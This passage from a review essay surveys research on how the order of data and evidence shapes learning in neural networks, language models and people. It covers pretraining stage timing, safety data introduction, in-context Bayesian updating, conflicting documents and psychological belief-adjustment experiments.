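Their experiments on small image classifiers suggest that spare capacity reduces the problem. The networks trained first on real images with random labels, then on images with mostly correct labels. Narrow networks never caught up with networks that had started on correct labels, while wide ones nearly did. In the narrow networks, the units that responded most strongly after the first stage were more likely to do so after the second, so these networks seem to have learned the later task with units already shaped by the earlier one. In the language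 experiments, larger models also trained on more data, so their extra size did not give them the same kind of spare capacity.

The second stage continued with the same optimizer state and learning-rate schedule. Pawlak found that raising the learning rate again removed most of the harm from an early stage in image classifiers, and the same change would be worth testing here. Harwani and Zheng tried a different remedy, replacing 30% of the training batches with English text that the model would also be trained on later. This lowered the final loss on English and the combined loss on both kinds of text, without adding training steps.

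### When to introduce safety data

Developers usually use post-training to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning can easily undo this. Some researchers therefore put safety material into pretraining. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when this material first appeared.

Researchers trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens each, introducing safety material from the start, after 20% of the tokens or after 60%. Until then, the models saw only text that the researchers classed as safe. A fourth model saw only safe text throughout. The safety material consisted of harmful web pages that another model had rewritten to explain the dangers, along with examples of harmful requests and refusals. In one version of the experiment, a special tag also marked harmful passages.

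In standard sampling, the model picks each token at random from the most probable ones. The harm tag makes another method possible, called *SafeBeam*, in which a program keeps several possible continuations and repeatedly drops those after which the model gives the tag a high probability. The researchers measured how often each model produced harmful content and found that the best starting point depended on which method was used to generate answers.

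| Test | Safest start with standard sampling | Safest start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Completing harmful text after pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| Harmful requests after post-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| Harmful requests after further fine-tuning on mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| Requests with an added text that an algorithm had optimised to defeat refusals | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

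After pretraining, the model that saw only safe text was the least safe under standard sampling. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model needs a general command of language before it can learn safety lessons well, and that lessons given too early may remain shallow. SafeBeam needs the model to link the tag reliably to harmful content, and an early start gives it more time to learn that link. A simple classifier separated safe from harmful text most easily when it used the internal activity of models that had seen tagged text from the beginning. This supports the second explanation, but both are still hypotheses.

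Introducing safety material early did not clearly reduce general ability. Average accuracy on seven standard tests was 37.2% with a start at 0%, 36.7% at 20% and 35.6% at 60%, compared with 36.1% for safe text only. Models trained on safety material early refused slightly fewer harmless requests under standard sampling, but slightly more with SafeBeam.

The main confound is the quantity of safety material. The model that got safety material from the start (0%) trained on mixtures containing it for all 600 billion tokens, while the model that first got it at 60% did so for only 240 billion. Sam and colleagues reply that more safety material did not consistently make the models safer. This rules out the simplest explanation, that more is always better, but an intermediate amount could still be best. Quantity alone could also explain most of the SafeBeam results, where the earliest start was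 best. The reported spread for standard sampling seems to come from repeated answers by the same model, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary if the pretraining were repeated.

### A benefit that appears one stage later

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, controlled for the quantity of data in one of their experiments. They pretrained models on general web text, post-trained them on a target subject, and then fine-tuned them on something else. In the main example, they post-trained on text about music and fine-tuned on text about chemistry to see how much the model would still know about music.

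In the first experiment, the researchers mixed none, some or all of the music data into pretraining. Every model then trained on the full music data until it stopped improving. Immediately afterwards, all the models had nearly the same loss on music, but after the chemistry stage, the models pretrained on more of the music data had a lower loss on music.

In that experiment, the models that saw music early also saw more of it, so the amount of data could explain the result. In a second experiment, every model saw each piece of music data exactly once, either in pretraining or in post-training. Moving music data to pretraining raised the loss on music right after post-training but lowered it after the chemistry stage. Feng and colleagues conclude that it is best to split the data between the two stages, because music data in post-training gives the best immediate results and early exposure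 protects against later forgetting.

The advantage of showing music early is one of the clearest order effects in language models, because the amount of music can't explain it. However, the music shown early was mixed with general web text, while the music shown late appeared alone, so the advantage might come as much from mixing as from timing. The models were also small, with 135 million weights.

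To explain the result, Feng and colleagues analysed a two-layer linear network in which some features matter for all three subjects and others matter only for the target. Each layer's weights for a feature grow at a rate proportional to the other layer's weights for it, so a feature whose weights are zero at the start of post-training stays at zero. Without early exposure, post-training can only adjust the shared features, which the last stage changes again. Even a little early exposure can start the growth of the specialised features, which the last stage doesn't change because its data don't involve them.

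In a real network, the weights for an unused feature are more likely to be small than exactly zero, so post-training could still develop the feature, but more slowly. In the two-layer version of the earlier parallel-pathway example, a single pathway on its own takes three times as long to produce half the correct output with a starting weight of 0.001 as with one of 0.1. The theorem therefore probably exaggerates the size of the difference, but it gives a plausible reason for its direction.

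The benefit also appeared when the target was instructions, when the final subject was music, and when the models had a billion weights. It remained when the researchers varied the learning rates and other settings. In the smaller models, retention improved further when the researchers mixed a little general text into post-training or randomly switched off units during that stage.

### Reading the order of stages from a model's activity

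The experiments described above tested for effects of data order on what models can do. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, looked for such effects in a network's *activations*, the numbers its units produce as it processes text. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a model with a billion weights, on six sets of questions and answers about famous people, one set after another. They replaced each real name with a made-up one, so the model could not have seen these names in pretraining. Each person appeared in only one set.

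Afterwards, the researchers gave the model a type of question it had not seen in fine-tuning, such as what a made-up name means. They averaged the activations over all the names from each stage, which gave six high-dimensional points. In a suitable two-dimensional projection, the points lay almost on a straight line, in the order of training. Four fine-tuning runs, with different names and test questions, gave nearly parallel lines.

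Averages can line up even if the individual names overlap too much to tell apart, so the researchers also trained a simple classifier on the activations. It could distinguish names in the first stage from names in the last with more than 90% accuracy, including names it had not seen in its own training. Neighbouring stages were harder to separate, especially the early ones.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues then tried to rule out simpler explanations. The classifier's accuracy fell to chance (50%) when the model had trained on all six sets mixed together from the start, when it had not been fine-tuned, and when they shuffled the stage labels. The most obvious remaining explanation was that the model was less confident about names from early stages because it had partly forgotten them. To test this in a version with two stages, they selected names so that both stages matched on seven measures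 of the model's output, such as how spread out its predictions were. They did the same for six measures of the size and distribution of the activations. At most positions in the text, the classifier did about as well as on an equally small random selection of names. Matching on measures based on the model's longer answers lowered accuracy by several points at most positions, so confidence explains some of the signal but not all of it.

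It is less clear what the line represents. Retraining on an early set moved its point to the recent end, so the line doesn't show when a name first appeared in training. Training longer on a set also moved its point in that direction. But when the researchers trained the model for 30 more epochs on all six sets mixed together, accuracy fell only to about 63%, even though every set was now equally recent.

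This remaining signal is a lasting trace of order, which by the argument about resting distributions means that the mixed training did not explore enough to erase the effects of the earlier sequence. Unlike Sweeney's method for finding such traces in the weights, this method needs only one model and some names whose training stage is known. The trace doesn't show that order changed the model's answers, however. The researchers trained a model to report which of two stages a name came from with about 80% accuracy, but they don't claim that models otherwise use this information.

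### Recovery before repetition

When a language model is trained on documents in a repeating order, it can start to recover what it has forgotten about a document before training returns to it. Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) call this *anticipatory recovery* in *Reawakening knowledge*. They fine-tuned a Pythia model with a billion weights on 100 news articles in a fixed cycle, taking ten gradient steps on each article. During the first cycle, the loss on the first article rose steadily as training moved on to the others, which is ordinary forgetting. During the second cycle, it rose until about the 60th article and then started to fall. By the time training returned to the first article, the model had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten in that cycle.

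The articles had no special connection, and no prompt contained more than one of them. The recovery disappeared when the researchers reshuffled the other 99 articles in every cycle. The recovery was weak in a model with 160 million weights and much stronger in models with 410 million or more. It also occurred in image models and, less strongly, in language models that started from random weights.

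Training on an article lowered the loss on the one before it in the cycle almost as much as on the one after it. Neighbouring articles therefore seem to become more alike inside the network, so that a training step on one also helps with the others nearby. The evidence favours this simpler mechanism over the one the name suggests, in which the model predicts which article comes next.

Recovery made a fixed order better than shuffling by one measure, the average loss on each article just before training on it. In the model with a billion weights, this loss was 1.03 with the fixed cycle and 1.51 with shuffling. The result adds to LeDoux's evidence that a repeated order can leave structure in a network that reshuffling would prevent. It has little bearing on usual pretraining, which goes through its data only once.

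### A design that shields earlier stages

In *Synergy over Discrepancy*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with 7 billion to 40 billion weights on four tasks: summarising news, answering questions, judging sentiment and sorting texts by topic. Their method divides the tasks into stages and puts similar tasks in the same stage.

This design should reduce the effect of stage order. Each task has its own *adapter*, a small set of added weights. The program leaves the adapter unchanged while training on other stages, so later stages can't overwrite it. All the stages change the model's main weights, but the program limits how far each stage can move them. This moves training closer to the case of separate, non-interacting weights, in which the commutator is zero.

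The grouping of the tasks affected the results in a test by Ye and colleagues on the smallest model. The share of exactly correct answers was 63.1% with all tasks in one stage, 63.9% with tasks divided randomly into two stages, and 64.8% with similar tasks grouped together. These figures compare ways of grouping the tasks, so they don't show how much the order of the stages matters. Order could matter more in ordinary fine-tuning than in this design, because every stage can change the same weights.

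### Contradictory facts in sequence

The most direct way to compare a model's learning with Bayesian updating would be to teach it two statements that can't both be true. One copy of the model would first learn that a fictional person was born in one town, then that she was born in another. A second copy would learn the same statements in the opposite order, with the same number of repetitions. A Bayesian who trusted both sources equally would assign the two towns equal probability in either order. The fact must be one that can't change, like a birthplace, because a later statement about someone's employer could mean that the person had changed jobs.

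Direct tests of this kind appear to be rare. Krasheninnikov and colleagues list contradictory statements in different training stages as a subject for future work. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, note that very few studies have examined contradictions within a model's own knowledge. They trained four language models on conflicting biographies of fictional people, but mixed the two versions together. In one model they examined closely, the conflict made predictions less certain only in the last eight of 48 layers.

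*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) also studies contradictory training data, but compares kinds of error rather than data orders. Its models could come to prefer correct answers when the errors in their training data were inconsistent, but not when the errors followed a single coherent false rule. This agrees with the evidence that networks favour whatever they can easily learn to predict.

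Other experiments teach facts in sequence but don't reverse the order. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), a model learned one fact and then ten others. When the later facts came as repeated statements, the model could still answer questions about the first one in only 8% to 9% of cases. When they came as varied examples, the figure was 44% to 48%. The form in which the model had learned the first fact made little difference. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also cite work in which fine-tuning on consistent made-up documents overwrote beliefs a model had acquired in pretraining. Late evidence can therefore override early evidence, but because the made-up documents always came last, the work doesn't show how much of their influence was due to their position.

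## Tests of how language models update on evidence in a prompt

A trained language model can adapt to new evidence without any gradient steps. If a prompt lists several English words with their French translations and ends with an untranslated word, the model will usually translate it. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. Gradient training produces the rule that the fixed network uses to update its predictions, but the rule need not share the flaws of gradient training.

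### Why training could produce Bayesian updating

Suppose a network trains only on records of coin tosses, using cross-entropy loss (*log loss*). Each record comes from a new coin whose bias is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. After h heads in n tosses, the Bayesian forecast gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) on the next toss, and no other forecast has a lower average log loss. A network that fully minimised its training loss would therefore make Bayesian forecasts about new coins, even though gradient steps had set its weights.

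Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, trace a broader version of this idea, that in-context learning is implicit Bayesian inference, to Xie and colleagues (2021) and several later studies. On this view, the examples in the prompt are evidence about which task the text comes from, and the model's prediction averages over the possible tasks, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

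The order of sentences in ordinary text usually carries information, since a later sentence may correct an earlier one. Training therefore rewards sensitivity to order, and a model would have to learn separately when to ignore it.

### Exchangeability and the martingale property

Observations are *exchangeable* for a forecaster who gives every reordering of them the same probability. The ten coin tosses were exchangeable for the Bayesian with a uniform prior, who gave them a probability of 1/2310 in either order. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that if observations are exchangeable for a forecaster in sequences of any length, the forecaster's probabilities match those of some Bayesian who treats the observations as independent once an unknown quantity is fixed.

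The *martingale property* means that today's forecast equals the expected value of tomorrow's. After six heads in ten tosses, the Bayesian forecast of heads, starting from a uniform prior, is 7/12. Another head would raise it to 8/13, and a tail would lower it to 7/13. The average of these two forecasts, weighted by the current probabilities of a head and a tail, is 7/12 × 8/13 + 5/12 × 7/13 = 7/12. Before seeing any new evidence, a forecaster without this property expects its forecast to move in a particular direction.

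Every exchangeable forecaster has the martingale property, but some forecasters with the property are not exchangeable. One example is the coin learner that moves its estimate q a tenth of the way towards each toss. Its next estimate is q + 0.1(1 − q) with probability q and q − 0.1q with probability 1 − q, so its expected next estimate is q. Yet the same ten tosses left it at 0.48 or 0.64, depending on their order. Failing a martingale test therefore rules out Bayesian updating on exchangeable data, but a learner can pass the test and still have a strong recency effect.

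### What failed in the martingale tests

Falck and colleagues use a drug trial to illustrate why the property matters. A company has results for 50 of 100 patients and repeatedly uses a language model to generate the other 50 to estimate whether the trial will succeed. The generated patients contain no new information, so on average they should leave the forecast unchanged. If they change it on average, the forecast for a patient can depend on whether the model fills in that patient first or last.

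Falck and colleagues used three kinds of artificial data: coin tosses, numbers scattered around a fixed average, and written records of whether patients had a symptom and a disease. They tested two sizes of GPT-3 (2020), GPT-3.5 (2022), Llama 2 7B (2023) and Mistral 7B (2023). They ran only some of the tests on GPT-4 (2023). Each model read a set of observations and continued the sequence many times. The researchers then measured how the continuations drifted and compared this with the range expected from a Bayesian forecaster.

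After 50 coin tosses, most models stayed within the Bayesian range for continuations of 25 tosses, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Models deviated more often in continuations of 100 tosses. On the scattered numbers, every model in the main test except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated from the Bayesian forecasts, even in short continuations, and GPT-3.5 deviated in other versions of the test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on the patient records.

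Another test measured how quickly the models' uncertainty shrank as evidence accumulated. A Bayesian's uncertainty about a coin's bias roughly halves when the number of tosses quadruples. The uncertainty of Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had seen few tosses. The larger GPT-3 and Mistral 7B came closer to the Bayesian rate. The fixed-step coin learner would fail this test because its uncertainty doesn't shrink at all.

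The long continuations are weaker evidence than the short ones because, as Falck and colleagues point out, small errors accumulate as a model generates more text. If each generated toss had a 1% chance of going wrong, 22% of the 25-toss continuations and 63% of the 100-toss ones would contain an error. But the failures on short continuations of numbers are enough to reject the claim that these models update exactly as a Bayesian would. The tests didn't reorder the observations in the prompt, so they didn't measure how large the order effects were.

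### The cost of using a single order

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models aren't exact Bayesian forecasters. Their reply is that the useful question is how much log loss the departures cost. They compare the forecast a model makes from one ordering of the examples with the average of its forecasts over many orderings. Measured against the Bayesian forecast,

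average excess loss of single orderings = excess loss of the averaged forecast + order-averaging gain

The gain from averaging is never negative, because the log loss of an average forecast is at most the average of the separate log losses. For example, the fixed-step coin learner's forecasts of 0.48 and 0.64 have excess losses of 0.030 and 0.011 bits relative to the Bayesian 7/12, or 0.020 on average. The average forecast, 0.56, has an excess loss of only 0.001 bits, so relying on one order adds an average of 0.019 bits.

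This example also shows that the formula holds for any forecaster. Averaging over all orders removes order effects by construction, whether or not the forecaster resembles a Bayesian. The case for approximate Bayesian updating therefore depends on how small the measured losses are.

Chlon and colleagues measured them for the 7-billion-weight and 14-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5 (2024). The models read 256 random symbols and predicted the next one. To avoid probabilities of zero, the researchers mixed 1% of a uniform distribution into each model's probabilities.

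| Model and task | Excess loss with one order, in bits | Excess loss after averaging over orders, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, two symbols | 0.020 | 0.002 |
| 14B, two symbols | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| 7B, four symbols | 0.039 | 0.005 |
| 14B, four symbols | 0.022 | 0.005 |

The two columns use slightly different versions of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the comparison is approximate, but averaging clearly removed most of the excess.

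With 256 examples, however, a forecaster who used the observed frequencies would do almost as well as a Bayesian. The two methods differ most when there are few examples. After a single example with four possible symbols, the observed frequencies give the other three symbols a probability of zero, and the models' averaged forecasts were much closer to the Bayesian ones than to these frequencies. They were still further from the Bayesian forecasts than they were with more data. For the 7B model, the gap was 0.116 bits after four examples and 0.005 after 256. In a harder task, where the model had to continue a list of number pairs related by a noisy straight line, its excess loss with the pairs in a single order was 0.39 bits after 25 pairs and 0.13 after 100.

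These losses are compatible with the failures that Falck and colleagues found. If a model's excess loss stayed at 0.02 bits per symbol, it would total about two bits over 100 symbols, and a dozen such sequences would usually be enough to distinguish the model from a Bayesian. A model can therefore forecast the next observation well and still be unreliable for generating the missing half of a drug trial's data.

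Averaging over orders made less difference on practical tasks. Chlon and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B eight solved examples in 16 orders and tested it on 1,200 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Averaging reduced the log loss from 0.7235 to 0.7212. Accuracy rose from 69.9% to 70.1%, which was not statistically significant. Of the 359 questions that the averaged forecast got wrong, 319 were wrong in every order.

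Averaging over different orders of the evidence also helps some models more than others. When the prompts contained 3 to 60 pieces of evidence for a factual question, averaging reduced the loss by 0.104 natural-log units per token for Qwen2.5-7B and by 0.010 for Llama 3.1 8B (2024). Chlon and colleagues acknowledge that order effects are sometimes harmful and that their results don't show that the models contain a literal posterior. They also warn against averaging when the order carries information, as in a chronology.

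### Where the order effects come from

A language model receives information about the position of each token. This information can cause unwanted order effects in one task but be essential in another. When Chlon and colleagues restarted the position numbers at every example, the variance in Qwen2.5-7B's forecasts across orderings of the examples fell by a factor of 21, although its log loss rose slightly. In a second task, where the first example determined the correct answer, the same change raised the log loss from 0.12 to 0.66.

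They also trained small transformers from scratch on coin tosses. Without position information, these networks made the same forecasts for every order of the tosses, up to rounding error. But they combined information from all the tokens symmetrically, whereas most language models have a *causal mask*, which lets each token draw only on earlier ones. Li, Ding and Hu (2026) proved in *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* that such a mask can itself make the predictions of a simplified one-layer network depend on the order of tasks in a prompt. Removing position numbers from an ordinary language model may therefore not remove all its order effects. Their proof concerns prompts that contain several different tasks, not reordered evidence about a single task.

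### A game with four buttons

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, estimated how much weight people and models give to early and late evidence. In each game, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the other three show red half the time. The player picks one of the available buttons and sees a colour in each of 2 to 15 rounds, then names the biased button. Each red multiplies the odds that the picked button is the biased one, relative to any other, by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Each green multiplies them by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, so one green outweighs two reds from the same button, regardless of order.

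In one 15-round game, button C had shown five reds and two greens, and button A three reds and one green. Under Bayes' rule, A had a probability of 44% and C 29%. The researchers gave this record to gpt-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. At low reasoning effort, the model's written reasoning mentioned only that C had been red twice, which matches the first two rounds, and it answered C. At high effort, it listed every round and answered A, although it compared the shares of reds instead of applying Bayes' rule.

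To separate primacy from recency, Guiomar and colleagues fitted a memory parameter β to each player's choices. At β = 0, every observation counts equally. A positive β shrinks an observation's weight by a factor of e^(−β) with each later round, which produces recency. With a negative β, the first observation keeps its full weight and each later one counts for less, which produces primacy.

For the 46 people who completed the study, the pooled value was 0.081, a mild recency effect. At that value, the first observation in a 15-round game counts about 32% as much as the last. The table gives the values for the eight models, all from 2025, that the researchers tested at two levels of reasoning effort.

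| Model | β at low effort | β at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −0.037 | −0.005 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.101 | −0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.071 | −0.037 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.255 | −0.056 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.224 | −0.020 |
| Grok 3 mini | −0.012 | 0.013 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −0.089 | −0.013 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −2.337 | −0.047 |

At high effort, all eight models were closer to equal weighting than the pooled human value was, and seven had a slight primacy effect. For GPT-5 in a 15-round game, the last observation counts for about 60% as much as the first at low effort and 93% at high effort. For gpt-oss-20b at low effort, the second observation counts for only about a tenth as much as the first.

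These are estimates from a fitted model of behaviour, because the players chose their own evidence and the researchers did not present the same evidence in reverse order. The parameter is also hard to estimate for players who choose almost at random, as several models did when they answered without reasoning. People saw a graphical version of the game while the models read a written one, which may account for part of the difference in β.

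The best possible strategy finds the biased button in 67.8% of games, and people found it in about 61%, roughly level with the best models. High reasoning effort reduced the losses from poor final choices by 10.9 percentage points on average, and reduced the losses from poor choices of which button to try by only 3.0. Across all the models and settings, the losses from final choices depended mostly on how firmly a model's answer followed the accumulated evidence, and much less on β, so weighting the evidence more evenly was not the main reason that reasoning helped.

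The models in this game are among the newest in these studies. The results show what some 2025 models could do with enough reasoning, but the strongest models of late 2026 may behave differently.

### Conflicting documents

Chatbots that search the web often have to answer from several documents that disagree. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) gave models two documents about a fictional agency, crime or disaster, each with a different figure for the same fact. One was in the style of a reliable source, such as an encyclopedia, and the other in the style of an unreliable one, such as fan fiction. The prompt told the models to discard less trustworthy sources. The two documents appeared in random order among irrelevant ones, so the researchers could compare the models' accuracy when the reliable source came before or after the unreliable one.

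Llama 3.3 70B (2024) was more accurate with the reliable source first in all twelve pairings of sources, typically by 7 to 19 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant in eleven. GPT-4o (2024) tended to be more accurate with the reliable source last, significantly so in eight pairings, by up to about 22 points. Gemma 3 27B and o3-mini (both 2025) showed no consistent effect, and order made a significant difference in only a few pairings across the two models. Therefore, no primacy or recency effect among documents holds for all language models.

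The order effect in GPT-4o was largest when the unreliable source was Reddit or fan fiction and smallest when it was an unattributed conspiratorial text. Order may matter less when a source is plainly unreliable, but GPT-4o also made fewer errors in those cases, which limited how large an order effect could be. Order didn't explain all the mistakes, since even the models with strong order effects made errors in both orders.

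*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) reports a primacy effect in all four models tested: Llama 3.1 70B (2024) and versions of DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3 (all 2025). Each model first answered a contested yes-or-no question from its own knowledge and then read one document on each side. The models were more likely to keep their original answer when the document supporting it came first. For Llama 3.1 70B, the difference was 3.5%, much smaller than the differences Ahdritz and Kleiman found for its successor. However, the tasks were different. Naphade measured how often a model kept its answer, while Ahdritz and Kleiman measured how often it used the reliable source.

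A preference for earlier documents may be rational. Search engines usually put the most relevant results first, so a model could have learned to treat position as evidence of relevance. In both studies position was uninformative, but the prompts didn't include this information.

Naphade also found a departure from Bayesian updating that doesn't involve order. When all the documents opposed a model's original answer, several paraphrases of one document changed that answer more often than the same number of different documents did. The rates for Llama 3.1 70B were 69.8% with paraphrases and 62.9% with different documents, and the other three models showed the same pattern. A Bayesian who recognised the repetition would count the argument only once. Another model had written the paraphrases, so they may have been clearer than the original web pages, which could explain some of the difference.

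## Experiments comparing people with networks

In the four-button game, people gave recent observations slightly more weight than earlier ones. Bayes' rule is a standard for how people should weigh observations, and psychologists have separate models of how they actually do. This distinction matters when comparing people with networks, because the two can behave alike either by making the same error or by both coming close to the standard.

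### The belief-adjustment model

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published an influential model of how people revise their beliefs in 1992. In their *belief-adjustment model*, a person starts from a current belief, the anchor, and adjusts it to take account of new evidence. The belief is a number between 0 and 1, and each piece of evidence has a strength between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, the adjustments are

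supporting evidence: new belief = old belief + strength × (1 − old belief)

opposing evidence: new belief = old belief − strength × old belief

*Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993) describes the result as a contrast effect, in which the stronger a belief is, the more opposing evidence lowers it and the less supporting evidence raises it.

Bayesian probabilities follow this pattern only in part. As a Bayesian's belief approaches certainty, supporting evidence raises it less, but opposing evidence also lowers it less. Opposing evidence that lowers a belief from 50% to 33% would lower a Bayesian's belief of 99% only to 98%, but the model's to 66%. The model therefore lowers strong beliefs too much in response to opposing evidence, and this makes order matter. Suppose supporting evidence of strength 1/3 raises a belief from 1/2 to 2/3.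 A Bayesian would make the same change for evidence that is twice as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Equally strong opposing evidence would then return the Bayesian's belief to 1/2, but it lowers the model's to 4/9. If the opposing evidence comes first, the model ends at 5/9. Both orders show recency, meaning that the later evidence has more influence. The gap between the two results always equals the product of the two strengths, here 1/9, so stronger conflicting evidence produces larger order effects.

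The order effect disappears when all the evidence points the same way, because each supporting item multiplies the remaining distance to certainty by (1 − strength), and the order of multiplication doesn't change the result.

If every item has a strength of 0.1, these are exactly the steps of the one-weight coin learner. Gradient descent on a squared error can therefore share a formula with a psychological model of human judgment. The likeness is only in behaviour and gives no reason to think that the brain computes gradients.

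The model's predictions also depend on when people state their beliefs. In a *step-by-step* task, they give an answer after every item. In an *end-of-sequence* task, they answer once, after seeing everything. The first item may then become the anchor, and a single adjustment has to cover all the others, which tends to give the first item too much weight. For short sequences of simple items, the predictions are:

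| Evidence | Answers after every item | One answer at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Recency | Primacy |
| All pointing the same way | No order effect | Primacy |

Under the model's assumptions, people process complicated items one at a time even when they answer only at the end, so mixed evidence produces recency in both kinds of task. Long sequences push judgments towards primacy, because people become less responsive to new items.

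Several experiments support the step-by-step predictions. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports recency when evidence conflicted, and larger effects when the items differed more in strength. The effect persisted after training to help participants understand the task. In *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010), participants classified aircraft as hostile or commercial from two clues, the route and an identification signal. They learned how reliable the clues were from examples with feedback, but the order of the clues still affected their beliefs.

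### Beads and an unreliable sense of earlier beliefs

The model predicts the direction of an order effect, but measuring its size requires longer sequences in which only the order changes. In *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating and real-world beliefs*, Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues (2022) told participants that a hidden box contained mostly blue or mostly green beads and gave the size of the majority. Participants estimated the probability of each box before the first of eight draws and after every draw. The sequences came in pairs that presented the same beads in opposite orders.

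The 151 participants showed a recency effect on average. They gave the correct box a higher final probability when most of the beads in its colour came late, and the difference was larger for more lopsided sequences. A second study found the same pattern.

To describe it, Ashinoff and colleagues used a modified form of Bayes' rule. The *log odds* of a hypothesis are the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the alternative. A Bayesian adds a fixed amount to the log odds for each bead of a given colour. In the modified rule,

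new log odds = ω × old log odds + evidence from the new bead

with the evidence also rescaled to fit each participant. If ω is below 1, the influence of every earlier bead shrinks with each new draw. At ω = 0.88, the value in the researchers' illustration, the first of eight beads counts only 41% as much as the last. A low ω also limits how certain a person can become. If the correct box has 60% of its beads in one colour and the person takes each bead at full value, then even an endless run of that colour can't raise the probability above about 97%.

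Most participants had an ω below 1, but some had an ω above 1, which produces primacy. The researchers call the more common pattern *base-rate neglect*, because people give too little weight to what they believed before seeing the new evidence.

Ashinoff and colleagues suggest that this may be a sensible response to a limitation, because people with only a noisy sense of their earlier belief do best to rely on it less. If so, people with a lower ω should also give more variable answers when they see the same sequence twice. Across the 267 participants in both studies they did, with a rank correlation of −0.46. The beads already drawn stayed on the screen, so forgetting their colours can't be the explanation. The correlation doesn't establish that the noise causes the recency, but it shows why the choice of standard matters, since answers that are wrong by Bayes' rule can still be the best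 available to someone with an imprecise sense of their earlier belief.

### Most people may show no order effect

An average recency effect can hide large differences between people. Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, had participants draw four cards, with replacement, from one of two decks and report the probability of each deck after every card. Each person saw several sequences in which three cards favoured one deck and one favoured the other, and the position of the odd card varied.

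In one version, 60% of the cards in each deck were the deck's main colour. Of 47 participants, 14 gave probabilities that were 38 percentage points lower on average when the odd card came last. The other 33 showed no order effect. In another version, where 80% of the cards were the main colour, 11 of 48 participants showed an order effect. Both groups exclude people who made basic mistakes, such as updating in the wrong direction, in at least half of their decisions.

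In the first version, the odd card lowered the average final answer by about 10 points more when it came last, but this average describes neither group. The mild recency in the pooled human results from the four-button game could likewise come from a strongly affected minority. The overreaction was also brief, as the affected participants' answers returned to roughly the level they gave for other orders after one more card agreed with the majority.

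Sarnoff's second finding is a problem for both formulas above, which assume that the current belief summarises all the earlier evidence. To test this assumption, Sarnoff also told each participant a range of starting probabilities, each followed by a single card. If the assumption held, a person who had reached 70% by drawing cards would respond to the next card as if they had been told the probability was 70%, but answers tended to be more extreme after a sequence of cards. In the first version, the gap reached 13 points among people who showed no order effect.

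Sarnoff takes this as a sign that people consider the cards as a set. The screen showed every card drawn so far, so a participant could count three blue cards out of four, and a count doesn't depend on order. Each step of gradient training uses only the current weights, the optimizer state and the current batch, so it can't count over all the earlier examples in this way. A language model reading a prompt is closer to Sarnoff's participants, because it can use all the earlier items when it answers.

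### Evidence spread over weeks

Most of these experiments last minutes, while people often learn from events that are days apart. Rottman and Zhang (2025), in *Learning about causal relations that change over time*, asked 186 people to judge whether a fictional medicine caused a side effect. Each participant did two versions of the task on their phone, one with 24 cases shown one after another and one with a single case a day for 24 days. In half of the cases, the side effect was much more common with the medicine than without it, and in the other half the medicine made no difference. Some participants saw the half where the medicine made a difference first, and others saw it last.

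None of the five measures of overall judgment showed a significant order effect when the cases came in quick succession. When the cases came daily, four of the measures showed recency and none showed primacy. The daily effects were modest, at most about half a standard deviation. The main analysis found no significant differences between the two versions, so the experiment doesn't establish that a slower pace causes recency.

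A recency effect can be reasonable here, because the medicine's effect changed, most participants noticed, and recent cases better predict what it will do tomorrow. But one question asked for the average effect over all 24 days, for which order is irrelevant. In the daily version, the recency effect was largest for that question, so a focus on the future can't explain the whole pattern. Rottman and Zhang note that earlier studies of causal learning found primacy in some cases and recency in others, usually with small effects.

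### Choosing between two shapes

Psychologists have long known that people prefer simple explanations, but it is harder to tell whether this preference is as strong as Bayes' rule implies it should be. *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making* (Piasini, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured this with a visual task. Participants saw two shapes, one above the other, and ten red dots. The computer had picked a hidden point on one of the shapes and scattered the dots randomly around it. Participants judged which shape the dots came from. The instructions described the shapes as flower beds and the dots as seeds from one flower.

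One pair consisted of a point and a short line. If the dots are equally close to both, the best location on the line explains them as well as the point does. But a Bayesian averages over every location on the line, and most of them fit worse than the best one. This penalty on the line is the Bayesian Occam factor. With the spread of dots in the experiment, it makes the point about 1.4 times as probable as the line when the dots are level with the line's middle.

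Piasini and colleagues used a standard approximation that splits the Bayesian penalty for complexity into four components, including one that they derived themselves, and designed a pair of shapes to test each:

- **Dimensionality** is the number of adjustable parameters. A point has none and a line has one.
- **Boundary** matters when the best-fitting location is at the end of a shape, where fewer neighbouring locations also fit well. The test compared a horizontal line with a vertical one of the same length.
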